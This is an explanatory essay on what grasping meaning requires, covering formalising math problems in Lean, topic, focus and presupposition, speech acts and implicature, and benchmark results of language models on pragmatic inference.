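Tang and colleagues found that a language model handles "Remove the jar from Box 2" by marking the jar as removed, regardless of which box it was in. This works as long as there is only one jar. They predicted that it would fail if Box 0 and Box 3 each held a pill and the one in Box 0 was removed. In this situation, CodeLlama omitted the pill in Box 3 too in 56% of cases, and the larger Llama 3.1 did so in 27%. Erasing the mark brought the pill back in about three-quarters of these failures. In another test, an object was taken out of one box and put into a different one. CodeLlama lost track of it 62% of the time, and Llama 3.1 only 1%.

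So the larger model had overcome one weakness and only reduced the other. Both models had to answer immediately. Many newer models write out intermediate steps first, which Tang and colleagues expect to help because each step depends on a shorter stretch of text. Their study also gives a reason to be careful with tests, since CodeLlama could answer the original questions correctly for a reason that had little to do with what "from Box 2" means.

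### From a problem in words to a checked proof

A shortcut of this kind is much less likely to produce a proof that nobody has found before. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open math problems, out of about 4,000 it had posed. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), almost all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt. In those cases, nobody was there to correct the model if it misread the problem.

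According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the results came with a complete, computer-checkable proof in Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write both a theorem and its proof. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) explains that a small core program checks each proof and that other people can export a proof and check it independently. The program rejects a proof with a sign error, for example. The day after the release, OpenAI had to withdraw three manuscripts because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems*.

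The checker guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement. It has no access to the sentence that the statement is supposed to translate. Suppose the problem is to prove that for every number there is a larger prime. The correct translation is:

∀n ∃p (Prime(p) ∧ p > n)

Beginners in logic sometimes write an arrow, meaning "if … then", in place of "and":

∀n ∃p (Prime(p) → p > n)

This requires only that for every n there is a number p such that, if p is prime, p is larger than n. The number 4 always works because it isn't prime, so the condition never applies. Lean would correctly accept this one-line proof, but it proves nothing about how many primes there are.

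Both formulas are true in every possible circumstance, like "17 times 19 is 323". If truth conditions are just sets of circumstances, they can't explain what the beginner got wrong. Inferences can, because we can infer directly from the formula with "and" that there is a prime above a million, but not from the formula with the arrow. A follower of Davidson would answer that a sentence's truth conditions depend on its parts, and that "and" and "if" contribute to them differently. In practice, a mathematician checking a translation will probably both go through it symbol by symbol and test what follows from it.

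As in LINC, a translation can also go wrong by leaving out what the author thought too obvious to mention. Fermat's Last Theorem is often stated as the claim that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no whole-number solutions when n is greater than 2. Taken literally, this is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A formal version must specify that the numbers are positive, and a system that omitted this condition could "refute" the theorem in one line. This risk applies to the OpenAI results because 78 of the 372 are counterexamples.

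The digest *AI for Mathematics* uses the term "semantic review" for a person's check that a formal statement captures the intended mathematics. According to Leech and colleagues, four days after the release nobody had confirmed this for the formal statements in the manuscripts. OpenAI had published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. For the others, mathematicians can compare the result with the problem in the literature, but they can't see the exact words the model had to interpret.

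Even so, the manuscripts are strong evidence that the model grasped what many of the problems said. It could have misread a few and proved something else, but misreadings can't plausibly account for hundreds of results. The evidence covers a favourable kind of language, though. Mathematicians define their terms, and what counts as prime doesn't depend on the listener's purposes, whereas what counts as green does. The model's failure to solve the other 3,600 or so problems isn't evidence that it misunderstood them, since mathematicians understand them and haven't solved them either.

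## What does it take to grasp what an utterance stresses and takes for granted?

Newspapers can report a single incident in ways that leave their readers knowing quite different things. Kobozeva gives these headlines, which she took from a 1979 book by the linguist Roger Fowler and colleagues:

- Police shot dead Africans
- Africans shot dead by the police
- Africans shot dead
- Africans died
- Factionalism caused deaths

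The two headlines that mention the police differ only in packaging. They have the same content, since each is true whenever the other is. Kobozeva thinks the passive plays down the police's responsibility by moving them to the end of the sentence. "Africans shot dead" leaves out some of that content, so it would still be true if somebody else had done the shooting. "Africans died" would also be true after an epidemic, and "Factionalism caused deaths" adds a cause that none of the others mentions. Writers have to choose a proposition before they can package it, and they do so by deciding what kind of event took place and who had a part in it.

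Some pairs of verbs differ only in what they stress. "Ivan sold Pyotr the skis" and "Pyotr bought the skis from Ivan" are true of the same deals, but the first stresses Ivan's part and the second Pyotr's. Speakers can't always swap such sentences. Suppose Ivan lends Pyotr a large sum, and Ivan's girlfriend thinks kindness is a weakness. Kobozeva observes that it's natural to say she disliked Ivan's lending Pyotr the money, but odd to say she disliked Pyotr's borrowing it from Ivan.

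### What the utterance is about and what is already in mind

The topic of an utterance is what it is about, and the comment is what the speaker says about the topic. Krifka (2007), in *Basic Notions of Information Structure*, compares "Aristotle Onassis married Jacqueline Kennedy" with "Jacqueline Kennedy married Aristotle Onassis". Both sentences express the same proposition, but if listeners keep what they learn on file cards, as the linguist Tanya Reinhart suggested, they record the first on Onassis's card and the second on Kennedy's.

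Russian speakers can change the topic of a sentence by word order alone. *Sobaka ukusila mal'chika* and *Mal'chika ukusila sobaka* both mean that a dog bit a boy, because the word endings show who bit whom. But the sentence that begins with *sobaka* is about the dog, and the one that begins with *mal'chika* is about the boy. English speakers would usually make the boy the topic by switching to the passive.

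Given information is what the speaker supposes the listener has in mind at that moment, and new information is what the speaker brings to the listener's mind. In the review *Linguistic Theories*, Sansò (2002) illustrates the difference with a book that is given in "The book is on the table" and new in "There is a book on the table".

Topics are often given, but they don't have to be. In one of Krifka's examples, "A good friend of mine married Britney Spears last year", the topic is the friend, whom the sentence introduces. Being given is also different from being known. If someone says "I've found your passport", you knew you had a passport, but you may not have been thinking about it.

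English speakers usually put less stress on given information, and listeners rely on this. Krifka discusses the sentence "Ten years after John inherited an old farm, he SOLD the shed." With the stress on "sold", "the shed" must refer to something already mentioned, so it is a disrespectful name for the farm. With the stress on "shed", John sold an outbuilding and may still have the farm.

### Focus and presupposition

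Speakers also use stress to contrast part of an utterance, called the focus, with alternatives. In Glanzberg's *Focus* (2003), "John likes JANE" contrasts Jane with other people John might like, while "JOHN likes Jane" contrasts John with other people who might like her.

Glanzberg takes another example from Francis Ford Coppola's film *The Conversation*. A professional eavesdropper records someone saying "He'd kill us if he got the chance" and worries that the people he recorded are in danger. After they become involved in a murder, he goes back to the tape and realises that the speaker said "HE'd kill US if he got the chance." With that stress, the remark sounds like a reason to kill him first.

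The focus of an utterance can be someone already mentioned, so defining it as whatever is new doesn't quite work. If someone asks whom Felix praised, the answer may be "Felix praised HIMSELF." Felix is the focus, although the question has just mentioned him. The new information is that he is the person Felix praised.

A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted in saying something else. Milićević compares "Our cat is called Tabi" with "We have a cat called Tabi". Both convey that the speaker has a cat named Tabi, but the speaker of the first presupposes the cat and asserts only the name. Linguists test for presupposition by negating the sentence. Someone who says "Our cat isn't called Tabi" still takes the cat for granted, but someone who says "We don't have a cat called Tabi" doesn't.

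Speakers can presuppose things that aren't yet part of the common ground, as long as nobody is likely to object. Krifka notes that you can tell a stranger "I had to bring my cat to the vet", and they will accept that you have a cat. But "I had to bring my gorilla to the vet" is strange to say without some preparation.

A listener who objects to a presupposition has to do more than say no. If a detective asks "How did you kill him?", the suspect can't deny the killing by answering the question. Kobozeva lists this as a manipulation technique because people find it harder to dispute what a speaker presupposes than what he asserts.

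When the guide at Waterloo said, "It was Napoleon who lost," he presupposed that somebody had lost. Glanzberg shows that stressing a word does not by itself create this presupposition. "John kissed JANE" is a good answer to "Did John kiss anyone?", but "It is Jane who John kissed" is not, because it takes for granted that he kissed somebody.

### The question that an utterance answers

One way to find out what a speaker is stressing and taking for granted is to ask what question the sentence would answer. "The police arrested the THIEF" suits "Whom did they arrest?" but not "Who arrested the thief?", which needs the stress on "police". Both versions are true if the police arrested the thief, but a program that stressed the wrong word would seem not to have followed the question.

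The American linguist Mats Rooth explained why the answer has to match in *A theory of focus interpretation* (1992). In his theory an utterance has its ordinary content and also a set of alternatives, which we get by replacing the focus with other things of the same kind:

- The police arrested the THIEF: {the police arrested the thief, the police arrested the driver, …}
- The POLICE arrested the thief: {the police arrested the thief, the neighbours arrested the thief, …}

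A question also has a set of possible answers. The possible answers to "Whom did the police arrest?" include that the police arrested the thief and that they arrested the driver. An utterance fits a question only if the utterance's alternatives include every possible answer. "The POLICE arrested the thief" doesn't fit this question because its alternatives don't include that the police arrested the driver.

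An answer can fit a question and still be incomplete. In *A Survey of QUD Models for Discourse Processing*, Fu (2025) explains the linguist Craige Roberts's account, in which a question divides up the situations that are still possible. If the only people Mary could have invited are Alice and Grace, "Who did Mary invite?" leaves four possibilities: both, only Alice, only Grace, or neither. "Mary invited ALICE" fits the question but rules out only the last two, so Mary may have invited Grace too.

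The question test also has limits. "John drank BEER" can answer "What did John drink?" or "What did John do?", so the stress doesn't show whether the focus is "beer" or "drank beer". Glanzberg points out that if someone asks "What about John?", you can reply "As for John, he drinks BEER" but not "As for what John drinks, it is BEER." Both replies give the same new information, but only the first has John as its topic.

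What comes after an utterance can be as informative as the question before it. Milićević gives three sentences about a man in a hat:

- The guy wearing a bizarre hat entered the bar.
- The guy who entered the bar wore a bizarre hat.
- The hat worn by the guy who entered the bar was bizarre.

All three sentences convey that the guy entered the bar, that he wore a hat and that the hat was bizarre. But "He ordered a beer" follows naturally only after the sentence that mainly states that he entered. It sounds doubtful after the one about what he wore and wrong after the one about the hat. A remark about how shabby the hat was would fit better after either of those two. A summariser could get every fact right and still produce a text that was hard to follow, because each sentence seemed to be about the wrong thing.

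Milićević uses a scheme that the linguist Igor Mel'čuk set out in *Communicative Organization in Natural Language* (2001). It has eight oppositions, which he regards as logically independent.

| Opposition | What it distinguishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Thematicity | Topic and comment | "A man killed a dog" / "The dog was killed by a man" |
| Givenness | Given and new | "The book is on the table" / "There is a book on the table" |
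| Focalization | What the speaker singles out, and the rest | "It was John who washed the window" / "John washed the window" |
| Perspective | Foreground and background | "Because of the rain, I am staying at home" / "I am staying at home (because of the rain)" |
| Emphasis | Emotional stress and a neutral tone | "I TOLD him" / "I told him" |
| Presupposedness | What the speaker takes for granted, and the rest | "Our cat is called Tabi" / "We have a cat called Tabi" |
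| Unitariness | One unit and several parts | "siblings" / "brothers or sisters" |
| Locutionality | Stating something and merely signalling it | "It hurts!" / "Ouch!" |

Mel'čuk's "focalization" is narrower than Rooth's focus because it requires the speaker to use a special construction. For Rooth, "John washed the WINDOW" has a focus even without one.

### When stress decides what is true

In the examples with the police and the thief, stress affects only whether the utterance fits. Adding the word "only" can make stress affect whether the utterance is true, because the speaker then claims that none of the alternatives is true. For "Mary only introduced BILL to Sue", the alternatives are that Mary introduced Tom to Sue, that she introduced Jane to Sue, and so on. For "Mary only introduced Bill to SUE", they are that she introduced Bill to Tom, to Jane, and so on.

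Glanzberg writes this as a formula, where a is the focus and P is the rest of the sentence:

only⟨P, a⟩ ↔ P(a) ∧ ∀x (P(x) → x = a)

If the focus is Bill, P is the property of being someone Mary introduced to Sue. The formula requires that Bill and nobody else has this property. If the focus is Sue, P is the property of being someone Mary introduced Bill to.

| Introductions that Mary made | "only introduced BILL to Sue" | "only introduced Bill to SUE" |
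|---|---|---|
| Bill to Sue | True | True |
| Bill to Sue, and Bill to Jane | True | False |
| Bill to Sue, and Tom to Sue | False | True |

"Always" can behave similarly. Rooth (2007), in *Notions of Focus Anaphoricity*, compares "Mary always goes to TOWN on Saturdays" with "Mary always goes to town on SATURDAYS". If she went to town on several Wednesdays last year, the sentence with the stress on "Saturdays" is false, but the other may be true. If she spent several Saturdays walking in the woods instead, it's the other way round.

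In a case Krifka adapts from the philosopher Fred Dretske, Clyde marries Bertha to get an inheritance. Suppose the will requires him to marry but doesn't specify whom. Then it may be true that he had to MARRY Bertha to inherit, since living with her would not have been enough, but it's false that he had to marry BERTHA, since he could have married someone else.

Writing usually leaves the stress out, so readers must supply it. The linguist Michael Halliday discussed the notice "Dogs must be carried". Passengers at an escalator read it as "Dogs must be CARRIED", meaning that anyone who has a dog must pick it up. If they read it as "DOGS must be carried", on the model of "Shoes must be worn", it would mean that every passenger must carry a dog. They choose the right reading because they know that escalators can injure dogs' paws and that most passengers don't have dogs.

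These examples are hard to reconcile with the division between the cognitive and communicative aspects. By Kobozeva's test, the two sentences about Mary's introductions differ in content, because one can be true while the other is false. But they contain the same words in the same order and differ only in stress, which speakers otherwise use for packaging.

Krifka prefers a single explanation for both uses of stress. In this account, focus always indicates that alternatives matter, and speakers can use those alternatives either to guide a conversation or to build the content of what they say. The two uses could instead be unrelated, since English also uses stress for other jobs, such as distinguishing the noun "REcord" from the verb "reCORD". Glanzberg argues that focus is part of a sentence's underlying grammar, so the two sentences about Mary are different sentences with the same words.

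Glanzberg also considers whether listeners might start from a basic proposition and use the context to strengthen it. He replies that neither the proposition about BILL nor the one about SUE can be a stronger version of the other, because the two are incompatible. They are in fact compatible, since both are true if Mary made only one introduction. But neither follows from the other, as the table shows, and that is enough for his argument.

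On Krifka's explanation, we can keep the two aspects but not the idea that they are independent. The stress supplies the alternatives, and what would make a sentence with "only" true depends on them. Some linguists think that "always" depends on the stress less directly, because listeners can also get the relevant occasions from the context. For "only", at least, a listener who ignores the focus can't work out the content. Ostapov's plan to represent the cognitive aspect by itself therefore works for "The police arrested the thief" but not for every sentence. Given a typed sentence saying that Mary only introduced one person to another, his program would have to work out where the stress belongs before it could write down a fact.

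### What language models do with stress and background

Some linguists think certain questions sound bad because the speaker puts something in the background and treats it as important in the same sentence. People find "Who did the custodian unlock the door while admitting?" worse than the same question with "by" instead of "while". On this account, the question treats the person admitted as important, but the "while" phrase puts that person in the background.

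Negating a sentence is one way to measure how much it takes for granted. If a woman didn't learn about the Civil War while reading the news, she probably did read the news. If she didn't learn about it by reading the news, she may not have read it at all. So "while" puts the reading more in the background than "by" does.

In *For GPT-4 as with Humans*, Cuneo, Graves and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 both kinds of task in January 2025, using 144 sentences from an earlier study of people. In one task, GPT-4 read a negated sentence and rated from 1 to 5 how likely part of the sentence was to still be true. In the other, it rated from 1 to 7 how natural sentences sounded, including questions such as "Who did Marcus write a letter?" They asked for each rating ten times.

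The more GPT-4 treated something as background, the lower it rated questions and similar constructions that brought it to the foreground. The effect was stronger than for plain sentences, with an interaction of −1.82 in the statistical model (not in rating-scale points). People had shown the same pattern. GPT-4 also showed it with newly written sentences, which it can't have memorised, though the interaction was smaller, at −0.29.

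Cuneo and colleagues then tried to change the ratings by changing the stress. Before the question about Marcus, GPT-4 read either "Marcus didn't write her a letter" or the same sentence with "HER" in capitals. Capitals raised the average rating of the question that followed by 0.44 points. Some of that rise may have come from the instructions, because the prompt with capitals also told GPT-4 to focus on them. The average also covers only the 72 questions rated below 6 without capitals, and choosing questions for their low ratings in one condition tends to exaggerate the improvement in the other.

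Kim and Misra (2025), in *Hey, wait a minute*, didn't ask for ratings at all. They examined whether a model's replies concern the main point of an utterance. In "The librarian, who likes pasta, is famous", the main point is the fame and the pasta is an aside. They used 300 items like this and ten models, which were versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 with between half a billion and eight billion parameters. For each item they took these steps:

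1. They split the sentence into "The librarian likes pasta" and "The librarian is famous".
2. They had the model write replies to each part, and kept the ten most probable replies to each.
3. They put the sentence back together and calculated how probable the model found each reply after the whole sentence.
4. They compared every reply about pasta with every reply about fame, 100 pairs in all, and counted how often the reply about fame was more probable.

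A model might favour fame just because it comes last in the sentence. Kim and Misra therefore repeated the procedure with "The librarian likes pasta and is famous", in which both parts belong to the main point. Models favoured replies to the last part more often when the other part was an aside, by about 14 percentage points in the statistical analysis. This difference was about 11 points larger in models further trained to follow instructions than in those without that training.

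People often use "Hey, wait a minute" to object to something mentioned in passing. When the replies began with these words instead of "No, that's not true!", the models' preference for the main point after an aside weakened, and the difference between the two kinds of sentence shrank by about 6 percentage points. But the models still tended to favour the main point, whereas people often turn to the aside. So these small models had learned the distinction but made limited use of the phrase. The experiment covers only one kind of aside, always in the middle of the sentence.

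The most direct test of focus is *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026). Pasternak wrote 282 pairs of sentences that differ only in focus. Each pair comes with a context that one of the sentences fits. Some pairs test answers to questions, and others test "only", "too", words like "always", or corrections. In one item, Larry's Pub serves drinks at the bar and nowhere else. The model should prefer "Larry's Pub only serves drinks at the BAR" to "Larry's Pub only serves DRINKS at the bar", which doesn't follow because the pub may also serve food at the bar.

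Pasternak marked the focus in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics, and tested seventeen models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with 600 million to 35 billion parameters. He measured their performance by comparing the probabilities that each model gave to the two sentences, asking it to choose between them, and asking separately whether each sentence was acceptable.

All seventeen models did better than chance when judged by the probabilities they assigned. When asked to choose, small models did badly, but the largest Gemma model, with 31 billion parameters, chose correctly 95.3% of the time with one version of the prompt. Asking about one sentence at a time generally worked less well. Larger models also did slightly better than chance when Pasternak removed the context, so some of the preferred sentences must have been more natural on their own, but this effect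 was too small to explain the main results.

To test whether the models could process only the usual kinds of emphasis, Pasternak replaced these with random strings of symbols, as in "Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday". Accuracy fell, but the probabilities were still better than chance for every model. The models can't have learned these marks from ordinary text, so they must have applied something more general about how one part of a sentence can stand out. Every sentence came with its focus marked, so the test doesn't show whether the models could supply a missing stress, as readers of the notice about dogs have to.

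The strange symbols reduced the accuracy of the probabilities more than that of the choices. Pasternak thinks this is because a model rarely writes unusual emphasis without a reason, so it is unlikely to write either sentence in a pair, and this obscures the difference between them. When the model chooses, the marks are already in the text it reads. He loosely compares this to the difference between producing and comprehending language. If the comparison holds, a model can use emphasis that it would hardly ever write.

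## What does it take to grasp what a speaker is doing?

A man whose friend remarks, as a warning, that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo may know the fact, notice where the stress falls and still answer "Yes, in 1815." To catch the warning, he has to work out why his friend is bringing up Napoleon now. Philosophers disagree about how hearers do this. Some emphasise conventions that link certain words to certain acts, and others emphasise reasoning about what the speaker wants. The disagreement matters for language models because a model can learn conventions from text, but speakers seldom write down why they say things.

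### Promises, threats and warnings

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin noticed that someone who says "I promise to return the book" is making a promise, not describing one. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), he observed that such utterances aren't true or false, but can go wrong in other ways. If a passer-by smashes a bottle against a ship and says "I name this ship the *Mr. Stalin*", the ship doesn't get a new name. Austin came to think that stating a fact is also an act, and that it can go wrong in similar ways.

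Austin separated three things that a speaker may do at once. The friend says that Napoleon lost (a locutionary act), warns the man in saying it (an illocutionary act) and perhaps alarms him by saying it (a perlocutionary act). The friend can warn the man without alarming him. But Austin thought that the friend hasn't warned the man unless the man takes the remark as a warning, so the reply "Yes, in 1815" shows that the warning has failed.

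In *Speech Acts* (1969), the American philosopher John Searle wrote the structure of a speech act as F(p), where F is the illocutionary force and p is the proposition. "Petya is leaving", "Is Petya leaving?" and "Leave, Petya" have the same p but a different F.

Grammar is a clue to an utterance's force but doesn't determine it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which might be a prediction or an order. You can also know an utterance's force without knowing its content, as when you know that someone has made a promise but not what they promised.

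Searle then asked what makes an utterance a promise. Suppose Petya tells his sister, "I'll come on Friday." In simplified form, Searle's conditions are:

- Content: p is about something the speaker will do.
- Preparatory: the hearer would like him to do it, he believes this, and it isn't obvious that he would do it anyway.
- Sincerity: he intends to do it.
- Essential: by speaking, he places himself under an obligation to do it.

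If his sister dreads his visits, the same words are closer to a threat. If he comes every Friday, he is only reminding her. If he has no intention of coming, he has still made a promise, but an insincere one. To tell these cases apart, his sister has to know his habits and what each of them wants, none of which is in the words.

### From "I have to work" to "no"

A hearer sometimes has to work out something the speaker means but doesn't say. In an example from *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022), Esther asks Juan, "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and he replies, "I have to work," meaning no.

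The British philosopher Paul Grice called what Juan conveys an implicature. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), he argued that people in a conversation expect each other to cooperate, and in particular to follow four groups of maxims:

- Quantity: say as much as the conversation needs, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or have no evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
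- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Esther could reason as follows:

1. Juan has said that he has to work, which doesn't by itself tell her whether he will come.
2. She has no reason to think that he has stopped cooperating, so his remark should bear on her question.
3. It does if his work is on Friday evening and would keep him away.
4. Juan knows that she can see this, and he has done nothing to stop her from thinking it.
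5. So he means that he can't come.

Esther doesn't have to go through these steps consciously. Grice required only that a hearer could work out the implicature in some such way. Juan could also cancel the implicature by adding "but I'll come afterwards", without contradicting himself. Trying to cancel an entailment produces a contradiction, as in "The dog bit the man, but nothing bit him."

Speakers can also convey something by openly breaking a maxim. In an example from van Duijn and colleagues, someone who is asked whether Sarah is a good colleague answers, "Well, let's say that she's always on time." The answer gives less information than the question calls for, so the listener suspects that there is nothing else good to say. In an item from *PILAPS*, a test for language models (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026), Lenny asks his date Bianka where she lives, and she says, "I live on the moon."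 She can't expect him to believe it, so he looks for another meaning and concludes that she doesn't want him to have her address.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson thought that hearers need only one of Grice's ideas. In *Relevance* (1986), they proposed that a remark is more relevant the more a hearer can usefully conclude from it, and less relevant the more effort this takes. Just by speaking to someone, a speaker implies that the remark will be worth the effort. The hearer considers interpretations in the order they come to mind and stops at the first one that is as relevant as expected.

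On this account, Esther is waiting to hear whether Juan will come, so she understands "work" as work on Friday evening. The answer then follows, and she stops looking. She doesn't first establish what he literally said and then ask why he said it. In another *PILAPS* item, a mother says "Our kids are pieces of taffy" about children who always stick together, and the theories also differ on how her husband understands this. For Grice, he notices that the remark is plainly false and looks for another meaning. For Sperber and Wilson, he thinks of what taffy is like, finds a property that suits the children, and never has to consider the literal reading.

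Psychologists have often found that people understand a figurative remark about as quickly as a literal one if the context prepares them for it. This counts against the idea that hearers always try the literal meaning first, though Grice never quite claimed that they do. The weakness of relevance theory is that nobody has a good independent measure of effort or of useful conclusions, so its defenders can explain almost any interpretation once they know which one the hearer chose.

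### Passing the salt

Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of someone at dinner who asks "Could you pass the salt?" and gets the answer "Yes, I could. Would you also like me to do so?" The reply is odd because it answers a question about ability and misses the request.

Searle explained in 1975 how a hearer could recognize "Can you pass the salt?" as a request. Everyone at the table knows that you can pass the salt, so the question must have another purpose. Being able to do something is a preparatory condition for a request to do it, so asking about your ability suggests that the speaker is making that request. Speakers can also make the request by bringing up its other conditions. "Will you pass the salt?" asks about the future act that a request is about, and "I'd like you to pass the salt" states the wish that makes a request sincere.

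But this reasoning would work just as well for "Is it the case that you have the ability to pass the salt?", which hardly anyone would use as a request. English speakers also put "please" into "Could you please pass the salt?", though it doesn't belong in a real question about ability. Searle accepted that some forms have become conventional for requests. The linguist Jerry Morgan suggested in 1978 that hearers could work out such requests from Grice's principles, but no longer need to because they know the custom.

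*VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives Indian examples that show why hearers need both reasoning and knowledge of custom. In one, a mother comes into her son's room at eleven in the morning and asks in Hindi whether today is a holiday. She is telling him to get up, and he can work this out because she presumably knows what day it is. In another, a woman answers an invitation with *dekhte hain, try karungi*, "let's see, I'll try". Hindi speakers recognise a polite refusal, but a foreigner who reasoned carefully, assuming that she was being cooperative, might well expect her to come.

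### How a listener gets from "some" to "not all"

If a teacher says "Some of the students passed", most people conclude that not all of them did, even though the words would still be true if everyone had passed. In Grice's terms, a cooperative teacher who knew that everyone had passed would have said so. In 2012 the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman turned this kind of reasoning into what became known as the rational speech act model.

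The model has three imaginary participants. A literal listener, L₀, rules out only the situations in which an utterance is false. A speaker, S₁, prefers words that would lead this listener to the truth. A pragmatic listener, L₁, hears the words and works back to the situation such a speaker probably had in mind. For a situation s and an utterance u:

- L₀(s | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(s) × P(s)
- S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(s | u) − cost(u)])
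- L₁(s | u) ∝ S₁(u | s) × P(s)

P(s) is how probable the listener finds s before hearing u, and ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if u is true in s and 0 if it isn't. The sign ∝ means that you scale the results to add up to 1. The number α, called the speaker's rationality, is how strongly the speaker prefers informative words. With α = 1 and no costs, the second formula becomes S₁(u | s) ∝ L₀(s | u).

Suppose the teacher can say only "some" or "all", and before hearing either, the listener thinks it equally likely that some but not all passed and that all passed.

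| | Some but not all passed | All passed |
|---|---|---|
| L₀ hears "some" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| L₀ hears "all" | 0 | 1 |
| S₁ says "some" | 1 | 1/3 |
| S₁ says "all" | 0 | 2/3 |
| L₁ hears "some" | 3/4 | 1/4 |

If not all the students passed, the speaker can truthfully say only "some", and so says it with probability 1. If all of them passed, the literal listener would assign the truth a probability of 1/2 after hearing "some" and 1 after hearing "all", so the speaker says "some" with probability ½ ÷ (½ + 1) = 1/3. The pragmatic listener, on hearing "some", compares these probabilities of 1 and 1/3 and raises the probability that not all the students passed from 1/2 to 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 3/4.

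A more rational speaker makes the conclusion firmer. With α = 2, the probability of "not all" is 5/6. The conclusion also depends on what the listener expected. If she thought beforehand that there was a 90% chance everyone had passed, then with α = 1 hearing "some" raises the probability of "not all" only from 10% to 19%.

The result also depends heavily on what else the speaker could have said. Suppose we add "some but not all" to the list, still without costs. A speaker who knows that not all the students passed now says plain "some" with probability 1/3, the same as a speaker who knows that all did. The pragmatic listener therefore stays at 1/2 and learns nothing from hearing it. Linguists call this the symmetry problem. The formulas alone don't solve it, so to recover the inference we have to give the longer phrase a cost or leave it off the list.

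*On the Same Wavelength?* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the model to a party game. One player sees a scale, for instance from hot (0) to cold (100), and a target number, and gives a clue. The other guesses the number. When the target was 70 and the clue was "early winter", people's guesses averaged 76. The best of the language models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, came about as close to the targets as people did, though people's guesses varied more.

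Qiu and colleagues then used a language model as the literal listener and added the calculation on top. This improved the models' clues but hardly improved the accuracy of their guesses, possibly because a language model's guess isn't really literal. "Early winter" names a time of year, so any sensible guess already takes the purpose of the clue into account.

### What language models recognise

Ruis and colleagues tested models on 600 exchanges like the one between Esther and Juan. They wrote out each exchange twice, ending once with "which means no" and once with "which means yes", and checked which version a model gave a higher probability. People were right 86.2% of the time on average. Without examples to follow, models trained only to predict text scored between 51% and 61%, when guessing would give 50%. Training on conversations didn't help BlenderBot, which scored 53%. Several OpenAI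 models trained on instructions written separately for each example scored just over 70%. GPT-4, tested later, scored 81.8%, and matched people when it wrote out its reasoning first.

In October 2026, van Duijn and colleagues still described scores on tasks like these as "overall well below human performance", but they cited a 2024 benchmark. Newer results are more mixed. For *PILAPS*, Cao and colleagues tested eight models on 1,886 multiple-choice items in English and Mandarin, including 718 short exchanges per language from the collection that Ruis and colleagues used. On the English exchanges, Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google's cheaper line of models, scored 85.8%, while the other seven scored between 63% and 75%.

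The hardest items come from two television comedies, the English-language *The Big Bang Theory* and the Chinese-language *My Own Swordsman*. In one item, Mark tells Tom he is ready to go home. Tom says he has only just arrived, and Mark answers, "Good, perfect timing." The model has to recognise that Mark wants a lift. In other items, it has to identify the ending that makes a joke funny or the meaning of an ironic remark. Ten native speakers of each language answered the same questions.

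| Percent correct | Native speakers | Gemini 3.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour, English | 66.0 | 78.3 | 61.7 | 26.7 |
| Irony, English | 85.0 | 95.0 | 85.0 | 48.3 |
| Broken maxims, English | 79.0 | 86.7 | 65.0 | 46.7 |
| Humour, Chinese | 66.5 | 85.0 | 78.3 | 10.0 |
| Irony, Chinese | 90.0 | 95.0 | 78.3 | 35.0 |
| Broken maxims, Chinese | 91.0 | 90.0 | 88.3 | 23.3 |

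Gemini scored higher than the native speakers on five of the six tasks and practically tied with them on the sixth. Each task has only 20 items, and all the participants came from one university. Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names but kept the wording of the scripts, so the models' training data may include some of the lines. For the humour items, the right answer is the original punchline. But they also switched off or minimised step-by-step reasoning in the models that have it, which may have lowered some scores.

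When models chose wrongly, they often chose the literal meaning. Such literal errors made up 76% of the eight models' errors on Chinese irony, but 15% of native speakers' errors. On broken maxims in English, the shares were closer, at 65% for models and 60% for native speakers. Asking models to consider the speaker's thoughts and intentions before answering reduced the share of errors that were literal, while general step-by-step reasoning slightly increased it.

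Singh and colleagues found the same tendency in their benchmark of 578 items in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Native speakers wrote the items, and many multiple-choice questions included the literal reading as a wrong answer. When models got such a question wrong, they chose the literal reading 59.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. In one item, a Punjabi parent says he will bathe in the Ganges once his daughter is married. All five models took this as a travel plan, but he means he will be relieved to have done his duty.

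Gemma-4-31B, the best of the five models overall, chose the right interpretation 86% of the time, but it was right only 43% of the time when it had to say whether a given statement followed from an utterance, contradicted it or did neither. Some of that drop may come from the answer key. If the parent means only that he will be relieved, it isn't obvious whether "He will travel to the Ganges" contradicts him or is left open. Singh and colleagues tested only models whose weights anyone can download, the largest with 111 billion parameters, and reported no human scores for comparison.

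The models that Arai and Ren (2026) tested in *DRInQ* more often erred by reading too much into a remark. *DRInQ* keeps a question the same and changes the scene around it. "Have you done your homework?" means "Stop playing and do it" when a stern father asks his daughter while she is gaming, and "I haven't finished mine" when a panicked student asks her classmates. Each item describes one scene and offers five interpretations, most of which would suit the question in another scene, so a model can't succeed by looking at the question alone.

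In one item, an older sibling "confidently" asks a younger one who is struggling with groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but models interpreted it to mean that the younger one clearly couldn't cope.

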